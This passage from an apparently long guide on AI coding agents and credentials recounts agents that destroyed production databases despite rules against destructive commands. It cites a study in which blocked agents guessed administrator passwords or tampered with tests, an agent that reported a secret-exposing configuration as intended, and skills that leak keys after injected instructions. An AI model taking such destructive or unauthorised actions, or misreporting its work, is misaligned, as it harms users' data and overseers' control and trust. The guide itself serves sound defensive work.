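3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live platform.
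4. The agent said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the live platform. The automated snapshots disappeared with the database, which held two and a half years of homework and other course records. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, and AWS staff found a snapshot he couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

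Fortune (2026) identifies a setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. That explains the duplicates, but the missing state file couldn't have led Terraform to delete the live platform, because without the file Terraform had no record of the platform. The danger came when the correct file was restored, because the same `destroy` command then covered the live platform.

Reading the planned deletions would have prevented the loss. Terraform normally shows them and waits for a "yes", but Grigorev's timeline says that the command ran with automatic approval. These commands save the plan and list every resource it would delete or replace:

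```
terraform plan -destroy -out=destroy.tfplan
terraform show -json destroy.tfplan | jq -r '.resource_changes[]
  | select(.change.actions | index("delete")) | .address'
```

The course database would have been on the list. After approval, `terraform apply destroy.tfplan` runs only the saved plan, and Terraform rejects it if the state has changed since the plan was made. A creation log from step 1 would also have shown which resources were duplicates.

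Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He has turned on deletion protection and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup into a new database and counts the rows in one table. It then stops that database, keeps it as a spare and deletes the previous day's. The count shows that the backup can be restored and queried, but the job should also check the date of the newest record, because an old or incomplete backup can pass a row count.

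### The Claude Opus 5 database reset

A preview command can itself be destructive. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records a case from 28 July 2026 in which a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the production database of a personal website. The developer reported on Reddit that the agent wiped it within ten minutes. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) gives a more detailed, second-hand account.

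The developer had connected the agent directly to the Supabase database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure. According to Prisma's *About the shadow database*, comparing against a folder of migrations requires a *shadow database*, a disposable database in which Prisma can replay the migrations. The agent gave the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

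Prisma cleared the database and began rebuilding it from an outdated migrations folder. Antipov reports that this reset all 22 tables. The site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

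Antipov says the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. It may instead have misunderstood the shadow option, since either mistake would produce the same command. Checking the database itself would have stopped the agent in both cases. A new disposable database has no tables, and this one had 22. Comparing its identifier with the production database's would also have shown that they were the same database.

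Prisma's documentation warns that using the same address for the main and shadow databases might delete all the data, but the tool clears the shadow database without a confirmation prompt. People also make this mistake when working without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes running the same command by hand and losing every table in a production database.

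### The agent's guess or the platform's design

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor's instructions and his own project rules prohibited destructive commands, but neither stopped the agent. Railway accepted the deletion without confirmation, kept the backups in the same volume as the data, and let a token meant for domains delete data. He wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. Madden also calls such cases tool failures, and notes that some tools' error messages include the option that skips the warning. Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma that has no reset command or shadow database, but anyone can check those messages.

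Abdelwahab stresses that nobody asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything, and adds that deployment scripts rely on the API to carry out authenticated requests. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* that many people online blamed Crane himself. Grigorev blames himself for his own incident because he had delegated the review of Terraform's plans to the agent.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether Railway tokens could be restricted. Crane says that every token had full access. Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to one project or even one environment, though he concedes that the setup page didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token limited to staging would have protected production, but Abdelwahab's list of token types doesn't include what Crane needed, a token that can only change domains.

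The agent caused the deletion and could have avoided it by looking up one volume. But Railway's design made the mistake much more damaging. Its dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same kind of deletion, so the company knew that people sometimes delete the wrong volume. It hadn't given the API the same protection. Railway has since extended the delay to API calls and backups. Tom's Hardware reads Railway's post as an admission of some culpability.

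A delay is better than another confirmation prompt here because it doesn't interrupt automated jobs and it helps even if nobody notices the mistake until the next morning. But it wouldn't have saved the website in the Opus 5 case, because Prisma cleared the tables without deleting the database, so there was no deleted volume to restore. Only a separate backup, or denying the agent write access to production, would have protected that data.

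## Using secrets without printing them

An agent with permission to use a credential can still disclose it. The invoicing program needs the database password in `.env` every time it starts, but nobody needs to see it. If the agent prints it, the password usually leaves the user's machine within seconds, even when the user is the only person watching.

### Where a printed password goes

Suppose the agent wants to know which port the development server uses, so it runs `cat .env`. The output contains the port and five other variables. One of them is `DATABASE_URL`, an address that includes the database password. The password then takes this route:

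1. The harness adds the output to the context.
2. The harness sends the context to the provider, the company that runs the model. It does so at every step, so in a session that lasts another 30 steps the password may make the trip 30 times.
3. The provider's servers process the text and may also log it, cache it or store it.
4. The harness saves the transcript on the user's disk, where a backup program may copy it.
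5. When the session gets too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. The model writes the summary and may keep the database address as a useful detail. Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next.
6. The agent quotes the output in a commit message, a log or a pull request (a proposal to merge changes, which other people review). Now everyone with access to the repository can read the password.

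A model that runs on the user's own machine avoids only steps 2 and 3. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same spread and points out that developers built these systems to keep and retrieve text. Deleting a message from the chat window therefore doesn't undo the disclosure, and the user may have to revoke the password.

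Printing some secrets does much more harm than printing others. A password for a test database that accepts connections only from the same machine is of little use to anyone else, while a payment key works from anywhere. The agent often can't tell which kind of secret it has until it has printed the value.

What happens at step 3 depends on the provider's terms. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) notes that consumer AI services may train on users' content unless they opt out, and that providers may retain or cache text even with training turned off. The terms can change quickly. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from xAI that it turned off default retention for all users of its coding agent on 12 July 2026. A user checking a provider's terms should find out how long it keeps inputs and outputs, whether a "zero retention" agreement covers the coding tool as well as the API, and whether sending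 feedback uploads the transcript.

### What Grok Build uploaded

The best public evidence on this route comes from a test of Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. In July 2026, a researcher writing as cereblab recorded version 0.2.93's internet traffic through a proxy (*What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, 2026). The test projects contained fake secrets, each with a unique marker, so any marker in the traffic identified its source file.

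When the agent read a `.env` file, both fake values appeared unredacted in the request to the model. They also appeared in a session archive that Grok Build prepared for xAI's storage. In a control run, cereblab told the agent not to read any files, and the marker from an unread file did not appear in the requests to the model.

But Grok Build also uploaded the entire repository to xAI, separately from its requests to the model, when given the same instruction not to open anything. It sent the repository as a Git bundle, a single file that contains commits and their history. cereblab cloned the captured bundle and recovered the text of a planted file that the agent had never opened. A test on a second repository gave the same result. On a 12 GB project, the storage uploads had reached 5.10 GiB when cereblab stopped the recording, compared with 192 KB of requests to the model. Turning off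 the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads.

The test has limits, most of which cereblab lists. It shows that xAI received and stored the data, but doesn't show whether xAI trained on it. The fake values didn't look like real API keys, so a filter for known key formats might exist and have missed them. Git also tracked the test's `.env` file. In the invoicing example, Git ignores `.env`, so a Git bundle would leave it out unless someone had once committed it. cereblab didn't test whether Grok Build uploaded ignored files in some other way.

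xAI turned off the repository uploads from its own servers. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), Elon Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded so far, and the company said it had never retained code from customers with zero-retention agreements. xAI also added a `/privacy` command, but when cereblab tested it, the command changed what xAI kept and not what Grok Build sent.

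A user called wetlink repeated part of the analysis on a second machine and then tested the local settings that turn the uploads off. They first reported that two of the settings did nothing, but corrected this after finding that leftover environment variables on the test machine had overridden them. Anyone who relies on an opt-out should test it the same way, with a fake secret and a recording of the traffic.

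The whole-repository upload was one company's decision, and the test doesn't show whether other agents do the same. The first finding applies more widely, because any agent with a remote model has to send that model the text it works on. That includes the text of `.env` unless something removes the secrets first.

### Ordinary commands that print secrets

Few agents set out to print a password. They usually do it while looking for something else.

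| Ordinary action | What it prints | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| `cat .env` | Every value | A script that prints only the names |
| `grep -rn DATABASE_URL .` | The matching line of `.env`, with its value | `grep -rl DATABASE_URL .`, which prints only file names |
| `env` or `printenv` | Every environment variable | `[ -n "$DATABASE_URL" ] && echo set` |
| `curl -v` | The request headers, including the one with the key | `curl -s -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}'`, which prints only the status |
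| `set -x` in a shell script | Each command after the shell has filled in the values | Turn tracing off with `set +x` before the line that uses the secret |
| `docker compose config` | The full settings, often with passwords filled in | `docker compose config -q`, which only checks them |
| `git diff` on a tracked settings file | The old and new values | `git diff --stat` |
| `git remote -v` | Addresses, which sometimes contain a token | `git remote`, which prints only the names |

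The `grep` command is easy to overlook because the agent is searching the code and may not be thinking about `.env`. Some other search tools, such as ripgrep, skip hidden and ignored files by default.

Error messages can also expose secrets, and they are harder to predict. If a key in a request header ends with a stray line break, Python's standard HTTP library rejects the header and raises an error that contains all of it, including the key. Failed tests can expose secrets too, because many test tools print both values in a failed comparison.

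Xia and Park found a real Azure key in an agent's session log. While debugging an experiment, the agent ran `ps`, which lists running programs, and the output included the command that had started the experiment. That command contained the key as a fallback value in case no Azure key was set. A scanner that looks for lines such as `api_key=...` could easily have missed it.

An agent can also write code that prints secrets later. In one task from the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), the agent restores a missing part of the configuration for syft, a tool that lists a program's components. The missing part includes the password for a signing key. GLM-5.3 copied the style of the neighbouring settings, so the password appears whenever syft prints its configuration. Claude Fable 5 checked the rebuilt program, saw that it exposed the secret values, and reported this as the intended behaviour.

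Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often agent skills contain this mistake. A *skill* is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent uses to do a particular job. They randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, searched them for code and instructions that handle credentials, and ran the 3,156 matches in Claude Code with fake credentials. Three reviewers then classified the results.

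They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. In the careless ones, 1,007 of 1,371 problems were values that the code printed or logged. When a developer runs code that prints a token, the token appears only on their own screen, but a harness copies the same output into the agent's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both of the user's access tokens. Another 110 problems were credentials in places such as command-line arguments, which other programs on the machine can often read.

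The 3.1% is probably a low estimate, because skills that didn't match the search terms were never tested in the sandbox. Chen and colleagues' count of 466 out of 520 skills leaking credentials during normal use looks too high, because by their own classification 237 of them behaved normally until the agent read instructions, planted in a web page or file, to reveal the key.

### How often agents expose secrets

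No one has measured the share of ordinary coding sessions in which an agent reveals a credential, and the available figures each measure something narrower. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies and lists the lack of shared benchmarks among the field's open problems.

The largest count comes from *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by 43% that year, so the number of secrets per commit fell. Most of these secrets have no known connection to an AI agent.

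In the most often quoted comparison, GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code exposed a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. GitGuardian identifies Claude Code's commits by a line in the commit message that names the agent as co-author, so it misses any commit where the user removed that line.

Commit length could explain most of the doubled rate, because Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as other commits for much of the year. By December, its rate had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, about the same as for people. The figures are also inconsistent. The yearly average is given as 3.2%, but the highest monthly rate, in August, was 31 per 1,000, or 3.1%, and an average can't exceed the highest month. The report doesn't explain this, so the fall since August is more reliable than either exact number.

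A commit count doesn't measure how often secrets reach a context or a transcript, because most command output is never committed. GitGuardian's analysis of data stolen by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware gives some idea of how secrets accumulate elsewhere. The malware had collected files from 6,943 machines, most of them servers that build and test code. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine.

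Two academic studies examined agents more directly, though they covered sensitive data in general, not only credentials. *AgentLeak* (2026) found that agents passed more sensitive data than necessary to outside tools in 62% to 86% of its scenarios, depending on the model. In over 65%, the data went into tool requests or logs but not into the answer to the user. The models are old and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the finding explains why reading the agent's final message is a poor check for leaks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, found that agents leaked data in ordinary tasks with no attacker, including agents that did the tasks accurately.

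Agents sometimes publish strings that look like API keys. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 such strings from 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post. The paper identified the strings by their format and doesn't report testing whether they worked.

### Using the six variables safely

The simplest way for an agent to protect a secret is to do the task without using it. The rounding fix only changes `line_total`, and its test can call that function directly, without a database or a payment key. If other tests won't start without settings, the agent can run them with a separate file of made-up values.

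Sometimes the agent does need to know what `.env` contains, for example because the program complains about a missing setting. This script lists the variables and shows whether each has a value. It uses python-dotenv, a common library for reading such files:

```
python3 - <<'EOF'
import re
from dotenv import dotenv_values
for name, value in dotenv_values(".env", interpolate=False).items():
    normal = re.fullmatch(r"[A-Z][A-Z0-9_]{0,39}", name)
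    print(name if normal else "(unusual name)", "set" if value else "empty")
EOF
```

In the example it would print:

```
APP_ENV set
PORT set
DATABASE_URL set
SMTP_PASSWORD set
PAYMENT_API_KEY set
SESSION_KEY set
```

The check for normal names is needed because even python-dotenv accepts a line without an equals sign as a variable name, so it could list the lines of an unquoted private key as "names". Six lines of output also match the count in the starting-state record.

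"Set" doesn't mean correct, since the value could still be a placeholder such as `changeme`. Suppose the task is to find out why payments fail, and the user has agreed to a test request. The agent can then check the key and print only the result:

```
python3 - <<'EOF'
import urllib.error, urllib.request
from dotenv import dotenv_values
req = urllib.request.Request("https://api.payments.example/v1/account")
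try:
    key = dotenv_values(".env")["PAYMENT_API_KEY"]
    req.add_unredirected_header("Authorization", "Bearer " + key)
    print(urllib.request.urlopen(req, timeout=10).status)
except urllib.error.HTTPError as error:
    print(error.code)
except Exception as error:
    print(type(error).__name__)
EOF
```

A result of 200 means the service accepted the key, and 401 usually means it didn't. The "unredirected" header keeps Python from sending the key to another site if the service redirects the request. The last two lines print only the type of any other error, which avoids the problem with stray line breaks.

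With other programs too, the agent can write a variable's name and let the program look up the value when it runs. `dotenv run -- python3 export_invoices.py` starts a script with all six variables in its environment without putting their values in the command. The script could still print them, so if its output is unpredictable, the agent should send the output to a private file and check the exit code first. `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer $PAYMENT_API_KEY"` is less safe. The transcript would show only the variable's name, but the shell fills in the value before starting `curl`, and anyone who runs `ps` while `curl` is running may see it.

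### Keeping the value out of the agent's reach

When a task needs a new secret, the user shouldn't paste it into the chat, because the harness sends it to the provider with the next request. Instead, the agent can ask the user to open `.env` in an editor, add a line for the named variable and reply "done". The agent then runs the listing script to confirm that the variable has a value. The secret is still on the disk in plain text, and the editor's Local History may keep a second copy. A user who prefers a terminal should use one whose output the agent can't read.

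A stronger method is to let a separate service hold the secret. The agent asks for a connection by name, such as "GitHub", and the service adds the key after the request has left the agent's environment. The user's development server works a bit like this. When the agent sends a request to port 3000, the server queries the database with a password that the agent never sees.

Kenney and colleagues tested a service of this kind, their own company's Corvic Security Vault, with 16 checks in September 2026. Code in the agent's sandbox contained no key but made a successful request to GitHub. The key wasn't in the environment variables or in the usual places on the disk. Three websites that send back whatever they receive returned no key, and a request to OpenAI's API failed because it carried no credential. The service therefore wasn't attaching the GitHub key to requests to other hosts.

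All 16 checks passed, but the connection to FRED, a source of economic data, failed because FRED expects its key in the web address and the service had put it in a header. The failed request didn't expose anything. The test is small, comes from the product's developer, and didn't cover redirects or attacker-controlled destinations.

A service like this hides the key but doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. Kenney and colleagues judge that it barely reduces the danger from a credential with too many permissions. The PocketOS agent, for example, could have deleted the same volume without seeing the token if the service had attached the token to the request.

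A credential should give the agent only the access it needs and expire soon after the task. If the agent needs to read invoices, the user can create a database account that can read only the invoices table, with a password that expires that evening. In PostgreSQL, the expiry date only prevents new logins, so open connections keep working. Many services make it hard to limit credentials this way. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to other tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant limited access without handing over a password.

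| Method | What reaches the context | What it still exposes |
|---|---|---|
| List names and test for values | The names, which reveal what services the project uses | The file, to any program the agent runs |
| Pass the value through the environment | Nothing, unless the program prints it | The value, to that program and any others it starts |
| User enters it outside the chat | The user's "done" | A plain-text copy on disk, and perhaps one in the editor's history |
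| Separate service attaches it | The name of the connection and the response | Everything the credential allows |
| Short-lived, narrow credential | The value, if something prints it | The permitted actions, until it expires |

### Read restrictions and ignore files

Telling an agent not to read `.env` is the weakest protection. In an informal test, the developer Roleke used the prompt to tell coding agents never to open that file, but they seemed to forget the instruction partway through the task and read the file anyway.

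Many harnesses can enforce a rule against reading certain files. If the rule applies only to the harness's own file-reading tool, the agent can still run `cat .env`. If it also blocks commands that mention `.env`, a Python script can still open the file, and so can the invoicing program, which might print its settings if it hits an error. The agent can therefore expose a secret without trying to get around the rule.

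In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models repair tasks that they couldn't finish because of obstacles such as a read-only folder. Some agents guessed administrator passwords or tried to read protected credentials. In 3.89% of runs, the agent made such an attempt or tampered with tests after it had seen enough to know that it needed help. The share fell to 0.68% when the agents had a tool for asking a person. Both figures include refused requests, so they measure attempts rather than successful leaks.

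An ignore file gives even less protection. `.gitignore` makes accidental commits of `.env` less likely, but any program can still open the file. Some coding tools have their own ignore files, which keep the listed files out of search results and automatic context. Whether these ignore files also apply to commands depends on the tool, so the user should test this with a fake secret.

The operating system can enforce a stricter rule. A sandbox can block access to `.env` for every program that the agent starts, including Python scripts. But then the agent can't start the invoicing program either, which needs the file. The user can instead run the invoicing program outside the sandbox and let the agent reach it only through port 3000. This works well as long as the program doesn't print its settings on its error pages.

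### What redaction misses

Automatic redaction replaces secrets in the output before the model sees them. It usually searches for known patterns, such as the fixed letters at the start of many API keys. This works for those keys but misses a database password like `blue-kettle-42`, which looks like ordinary text.

A harness can also load the real values from `.env` and search the output for them. That would catch `blue-kettle-42` but miss `Ymx1ZS1rZXR0bGUtNDI=`, the same password in base64, which web requests often use for passwords and anyone can reverse. The harness can search for common encodings too, but a program can always split or change a value in an unexpected way. If the harness treats all six variables as secret, it will also replace every "3000" in the output because that is the value of `PORT`.

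Xia and Park planted 852 fake credentials in 200 simulated sessions, some of them split up or embedded in longer strings. Replacing the values with labels still left 23.5% of them reconstructable. Their own system, SlotGuard, also tracks how a value reappears later in the session, and it leaked none.

Redaction can also stop the agent from doing its job. In a test of four models on 200 short tasks, replacing private values with generic labels cut each model's success rate from at least 93.5% to 2.5%. A model that sees `API_KEY` where a key should be may conclude that the key is missing. SlotGuard instead inserts a fake value in the same format and swaps the real one back in when a command runs on the user's machine. With SlotGuard, the models succeeded on 89.5% to 100% of the tasks.

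The researchers wrote the simulated sessions themselves, so the zero result covers only the kinds of secret they thought of. They don't claim that SlotGuard finds every secret, and anything it misses goes to the provider unchanged. Redaction is therefore useful as a backup to commands that don't print secrets. It also has to run before the harness sends or saves the text, because a filter that only hides values on the user's screen leaves them in the context and the transcript.

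## What to do when a secret has been exposed

Even with careful commands and redaction, a working password sometimes ends up in the chat, a command's output or a commit. The agent then has to tell the user enough to act on without making another copy of the password.

### What to tell the user

The message reporting the exposure should include the secret's name, the places where it appeared and the people who could have read it. A variable name such as `PAYMENT_API_KEY` is enough to identify the secret. Some tools also show the last four characters, which does little harm with a long random key but reveals too much of a short password.

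| What happened | Where the copies are | Who could have read it | What the agent should avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pasted it into the chat | Context, transcript, prompt history | Anyone with access to the user's account, and the model's provider | Typing the value into a command |
| The agent printed it | Context, transcript, any log the command wrote | The same people, and anyone who can open the log | Printing it again to check |
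| The agent found it in a commit | Every clone and fork made since that commit | Everyone with access to the repository since then | Deleting the line without telling the user |

A user who pastes a key usually wants the agent to use it, so a lecture doesn't help. The agent can explain in two sentences that the key is now in the transcript and with the provider, and ask the user to put a replacement in `.env` with an editor.

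If the secret is in a commit, the agent should tell the user which file, variable and commit contain it. `git branch -r --contains <commit>` lists the remote branches that include the commit, which usually shows whether anyone has pushed it. The agent shouldn't report the secret in a public issue or test the credential, which may belong to someone else. When GitHub cleaned up its own repositories, it involved its privacy and legal teams before running even read-only checks.

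### Why revoking comes before deleting

When a secret is *revoked*, the service that issued it stops accepting it. This makes every copy useless, including copies that people can't delete because they don't know about them or can't reach them. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* therefore lists revoking or replacing the secret as the first step, and adds that this may be enough to solve the problem.

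Deleting an exposed secret is often too late to contain it. GitGuardian points out that anyone can monitor new public commits through GitHub's API, and that people do this to find secrets. In their study of agent skills, Chen and colleagues found that credentials removed from 107 original repositories remained in more than 50 independent forks.

Many owners never revoke the secret. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026, though the figure covers only secrets the company can test automatically. Its explanation, that teams are afraid of breaking production, is plausible.

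HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets* warns that attackers can get back in if a team replaces a secret without removing every old copy, but this is true only if the old secret still works or helps someone guess the new one. The guide's example could leave the old secret working, because its commands store a new password in HashiCorp's Vault but don't change the password on the system it protects. The command for verifying the change also prints the new password, so an agent that ran it would expose that password too.

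### Who replaces the secret, and what can break

The account owner should replace the secret. The agent usually lacks the necessary access, and looking for a stronger credential would repeat the PocketOS agent's mistake. Many services also show a new key when they create it, so if the agent created the key, it would end up in the agent's context.

Soldani recommends revoking an exposed credential before doing anything else, while GitGuardian advises first working out what revoking it will break. The right choice depends on who could have read the secret. If it is in a public repository, the owner should revoke it immediately, even if that causes an outage. If it is only in a local transcript and the provider's records, the owner can first spend half an hour finding the programs that use it. When the owner can't immediately revoke a publicly exposed secret, GitGuardian suggests making the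 repository private in the meantime, although copies may already exist elsewhere.

Replacing a secret can break programs hours later. A program that reads its password at startup keeps using the old one until it restarts, and a nightly report may fail after everyone has gone home. Many API services accept two keys at once, so the owner can create the new key, switch the programs over and then revoke the old one. Replacing the invoicing program's `SESSION_KEY` would probably log out every customer. An encryption key is harder to replace, because data encrypted with the old key becomes unreadable unless someone re-encrypts it first.

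### Copies on disk and with the provider

Soldani recommends preserving the evidence before cleaning up, since investigators may need the transcript or log line to trace where the secret went. That evidence contains the secret, so only the investigators should have access to it.

Users most often overlook the copy of the secret in the agent's transcript. According to Anthropic, when a command prints a credential, Claude Code saves it in an unencrypted file under `~/.claude/projects`, protected only by file permissions. Claude Code keeps these files for 30 days by default, but users can extend that period. Willison (2025) had 379 MB of them and published a setting that keeps them for 274 years. A developer quoted by rentierdigital.xyz found five different secrets in 34 session files after about a month, though one person's count doesn't show how common this is.

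`claude purge` deletes a project's transcripts, saved memory and matching prompt history. It leaves shell snapshots, configuration backups, the session's folder of temporary files and any memory dumps, which can contain the whole conversation. Redacting the transcripts can also leave copies of the secrets. Ishannaik's *Every AI coding agent writes the secrets you paste* describes a tool that removes secrets from the histories of about 30 agents but saves `.bak` backups of the files, which would still contain the secrets.

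The provider has its own copy. Under its *Data usage* terms, Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for 30 days on standard commercial plans and on consumer plans with model training turned off. With training turned on, it keeps the data for five years. It also keeps transcripts sent with the `/feedback` command for five years, so a user shouldn't use it to report a bug from a session that contains a working password.

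Other places to check are:

- the shell's history file, if the user typed the secret in a terminal
- test logs, and the logs of any server that builds or tests the project
- build caches and container images, which may include a copy of `.env`
- the editor's Local History, and the agent's own snapshots
- commits, forks and pull requests

### What rewriting Git history leaves behind

Removing a password in a new commit leaves it in the old one. `git commit --amend` can replace the latest commit if nobody has pushed it, but the reflog normally keeps the original for at least 30 days. Expiring the whole reflog and running `git gc --prune=now` would remove the original sooner, but could also destroy the user's older stashes and other recoverable work. Revoking the password makes it unnecessary to take that risk.

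For commits already on the server, GitHub recommends `git-filter-repo`, which rebuilds the history without the secret:

```
git filter-repo --sensitive-data-removal --replace-text ../passwords.txt
git push --force --mirror origin
```

GitHub's procedure starts with a fresh clone. The tool also resets the working tree, so running it in the original folder would erase the user's uncommitted edits. `passwords.txt` lists the secrets in plain text, so it has to stay private and be deleted afterwards.

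| Where the secret was | After the rewrite and forced push |
|---|---|
| Branches and tags on the server | Gone |
| Pull requests that refer to the old commits | Still there until an administrator removes those references |
| Cached pages for the old commits | Still there until an administrator clears them |
| Forks | Still there until each fork's owner cleans or deletes it |
| Colleagues' clones and the user's original folder | Still there, and a `git pull` followed by `git push` can put the secret back |

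The rewrite also changes the hashes of all later commits, removes their signatures and can discard colleagues' work. It may help an attacker, because anyone with an old clone can compare the two histories and see what was removed. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) found that "deleted" secrets remained discoverable. An agent should therefore never start a rewrite without asking the user, who will often decline if the password has already been revoked.

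Rewriting history or deleting a repository makes more sense when the exposed information can't be revoked. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a repository with a check that blocked commits containing certain identifying terms. The list itself disclosed those terms, so the maintainers moved it to a local file. But the previous commit, which they had already pushed, still contained the list. The check kept passing because it covered only new commits. The maintainers judged a forced push insufficient and recreated the remote repository from one clean commit. GitHub generally advises against deleting a repository over a leaked credential, because investigators may later need its history.

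### Scanning before a commit or push

A *secret scanner* searches for text that looks like a credential. It can run in a pre-commit hook on the user's machine, or on the server, where GitHub's push protection rejects a push that contains a secret it recognises. Scanners combine three methods:

- Pattern rules look for known formats, such as the letters `AKIA` at the start of many Amazon keys.
- Randomness tests flag strings with high *entropy*, meaning that their characters are hard to predict. They miss passwords made of ordinary words and flag harmless strings such as commit hashes.
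- Live checks send the credential to its issuer to see whether it still works.

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on 818 public repositories. GitHub's scanner had the highest *precision* (the share of alerts that are real secrets), at 75%, and Gitleaks had the highest *recall* (the share of real secrets that a scanner finds), at 88%. *AssetHarvester* (2024) tested the same scanners on database credentials, and *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested other scanners on 194 credentials from web applications.

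| Test | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues, all types | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| *AssetHarvester*, database credentials | Each of the nine scanners | Under 50% | Under 41% |
| *Secrets That Survive Everything* | Titus | 78.4% | 20.6% |
| *Secrets That Survive Everything* | JSluice | 41.1% | 32.0% |

The database results matter most for the invoicing program. GitHub's scanner found no database credentials in that test because it had no patterns for them. Scanners have changed since then, but a clean scan is still weak evidence that `DATABASE_URL` is absent. The 88% is probably too high, because the benchmark's creators had used pattern rules to find its secrets. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) found that duplicates in the same benchmark can also significantly inflate the scores of scanners based on AI models.

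Secret scanners can miss credentials even in formats they normally detect. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) describes tests that placed the same generated credentials in different surroundings. Gitleaks 8.21.2 missed six of the nine types it normally detected when a closing parenthesis followed the credential, as in `f(AKIA...)`. Eight of 16 common following characters, including the comma, had this effect, and Mishra traced the cause to Gitleaks' published rules. The sample configuration in wshoffner.dev's *Secrets, Agents, and .env Files* installs Gitleaks 8.21.2.

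Mishra also ran three scanners on 292,527 lines of real code. Gitleaks raised about 0.21 alerts per thousand lines and TruffleHog 0.23, compared with 0.03 for Mishra's own scanner. Many of the Gitleaks and TruffleHog alerts came from fake credentials in the repository of Mishra's scanner, which that scanner's rules skip. In the other three projects, Gitleaks raised 12 alerts, TruffleHog 27 and Mishra's scanner 10. Mishra doesn't rank the tools, because the recall comparison covered only ten credential types.

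Checking whether a secret still works reduces false alarms. GitHub's cleanup began with more than 20,000 alerts, and about 18,000 of them came from five repositories full of test values and inactive credentials. But according to GitGuardian, about 46% of critical secrets have no check provided by the issuer, so a secret that a scanner can't verify may still work.

A scanner's report can also disclose what the scanner found. Basak and colleagues chose only tools that could print secrets in full, because they needed to compare the values. One of them, git-secrets, prints the surrounding code as well. An agent that runs such a tool in its terminal copies every secret it finds into the context. With Gitleaks, the agent can hide the values and print only the rule, file and line:

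```
gitleaks git --pre-commit --staged --redact --no-banner \
    --report-format json --report-path "$rec/leaks.json"
jq -r '.[] | [.RuleID, .File, .StartLine] | @tsv' "$rec/leaks.json"
```

### A database password in a test log

Suppose the agent runs the invoicing program's full test suite and saves the output in `test-output.log`. A test can't connect to the database, and the error includes the full `DATABASE_URL`. At 17:31 the agent prints the end of the log, including the password.

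The agent stops the tests and looks for other copies. To do this without printing the password again, it writes it to a file in the private record folder and searches with that file:

```
cp -p .env "$rec/old.env"
python3 - "$rec/old.env" > "$rec/needle" <<'EOF'
import sys
from urllib.parse import urlsplit
from dotenv import dotenv_values
print(urlsplit(dotenv_values(sys.argv[1])["DATABASE_URL"]).password, end="")
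EOF
grep -rlF -f "$rec/needle" . ~/.claude/projects ~/.bash_history
git rev-list --all | xargs git grep -lF -f "$rec/needle"
```

The search prints only file names, with commit hashes for Git, and would miss an encoded copy. The agent then writes to the user:

```
Exposed      the password in DATABASE_URL, for the login invoices_app
How          a failed test logged it, and I printed the log at 17:31
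Copies       test-output.log, this session's transcript, the model's provider
Not found    in commits or your shell history
Readable by  anyone with access to your account or backups, and the provider
Used by      billing-web, nightly-report, your server on port 3000
Next step    Please replace it in your own terminal, not in this chat.
             The old password works until you do. I can prepare the commands.
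```

A PostgreSQL login has only one password, so changing it would lock out `billing-web` at its next connection. A second login avoids this:

1. In a terminal the agent can't read, the database administrator creates the login and gives it the old one's permissions. `\password` asks for the new password without showing it:

   ```
   CREATE ROLE invoices_app_2 LOGIN IN ROLE invoices_app;
   ALTER ROLE invoices_app_2 SET role = 'invoices_app';
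   \password invoices_app_2
   ```

2. The user puts the new login and password in `.env` and in the settings of `billing-web` and `nightly-report`, then restarts the programs and runs the nightly report once by hand.

3. The agent runs the check below. Both logins should work at this point.

4. The administrator disables the old login and closes its open connections, which would otherwise keep working:

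   ```
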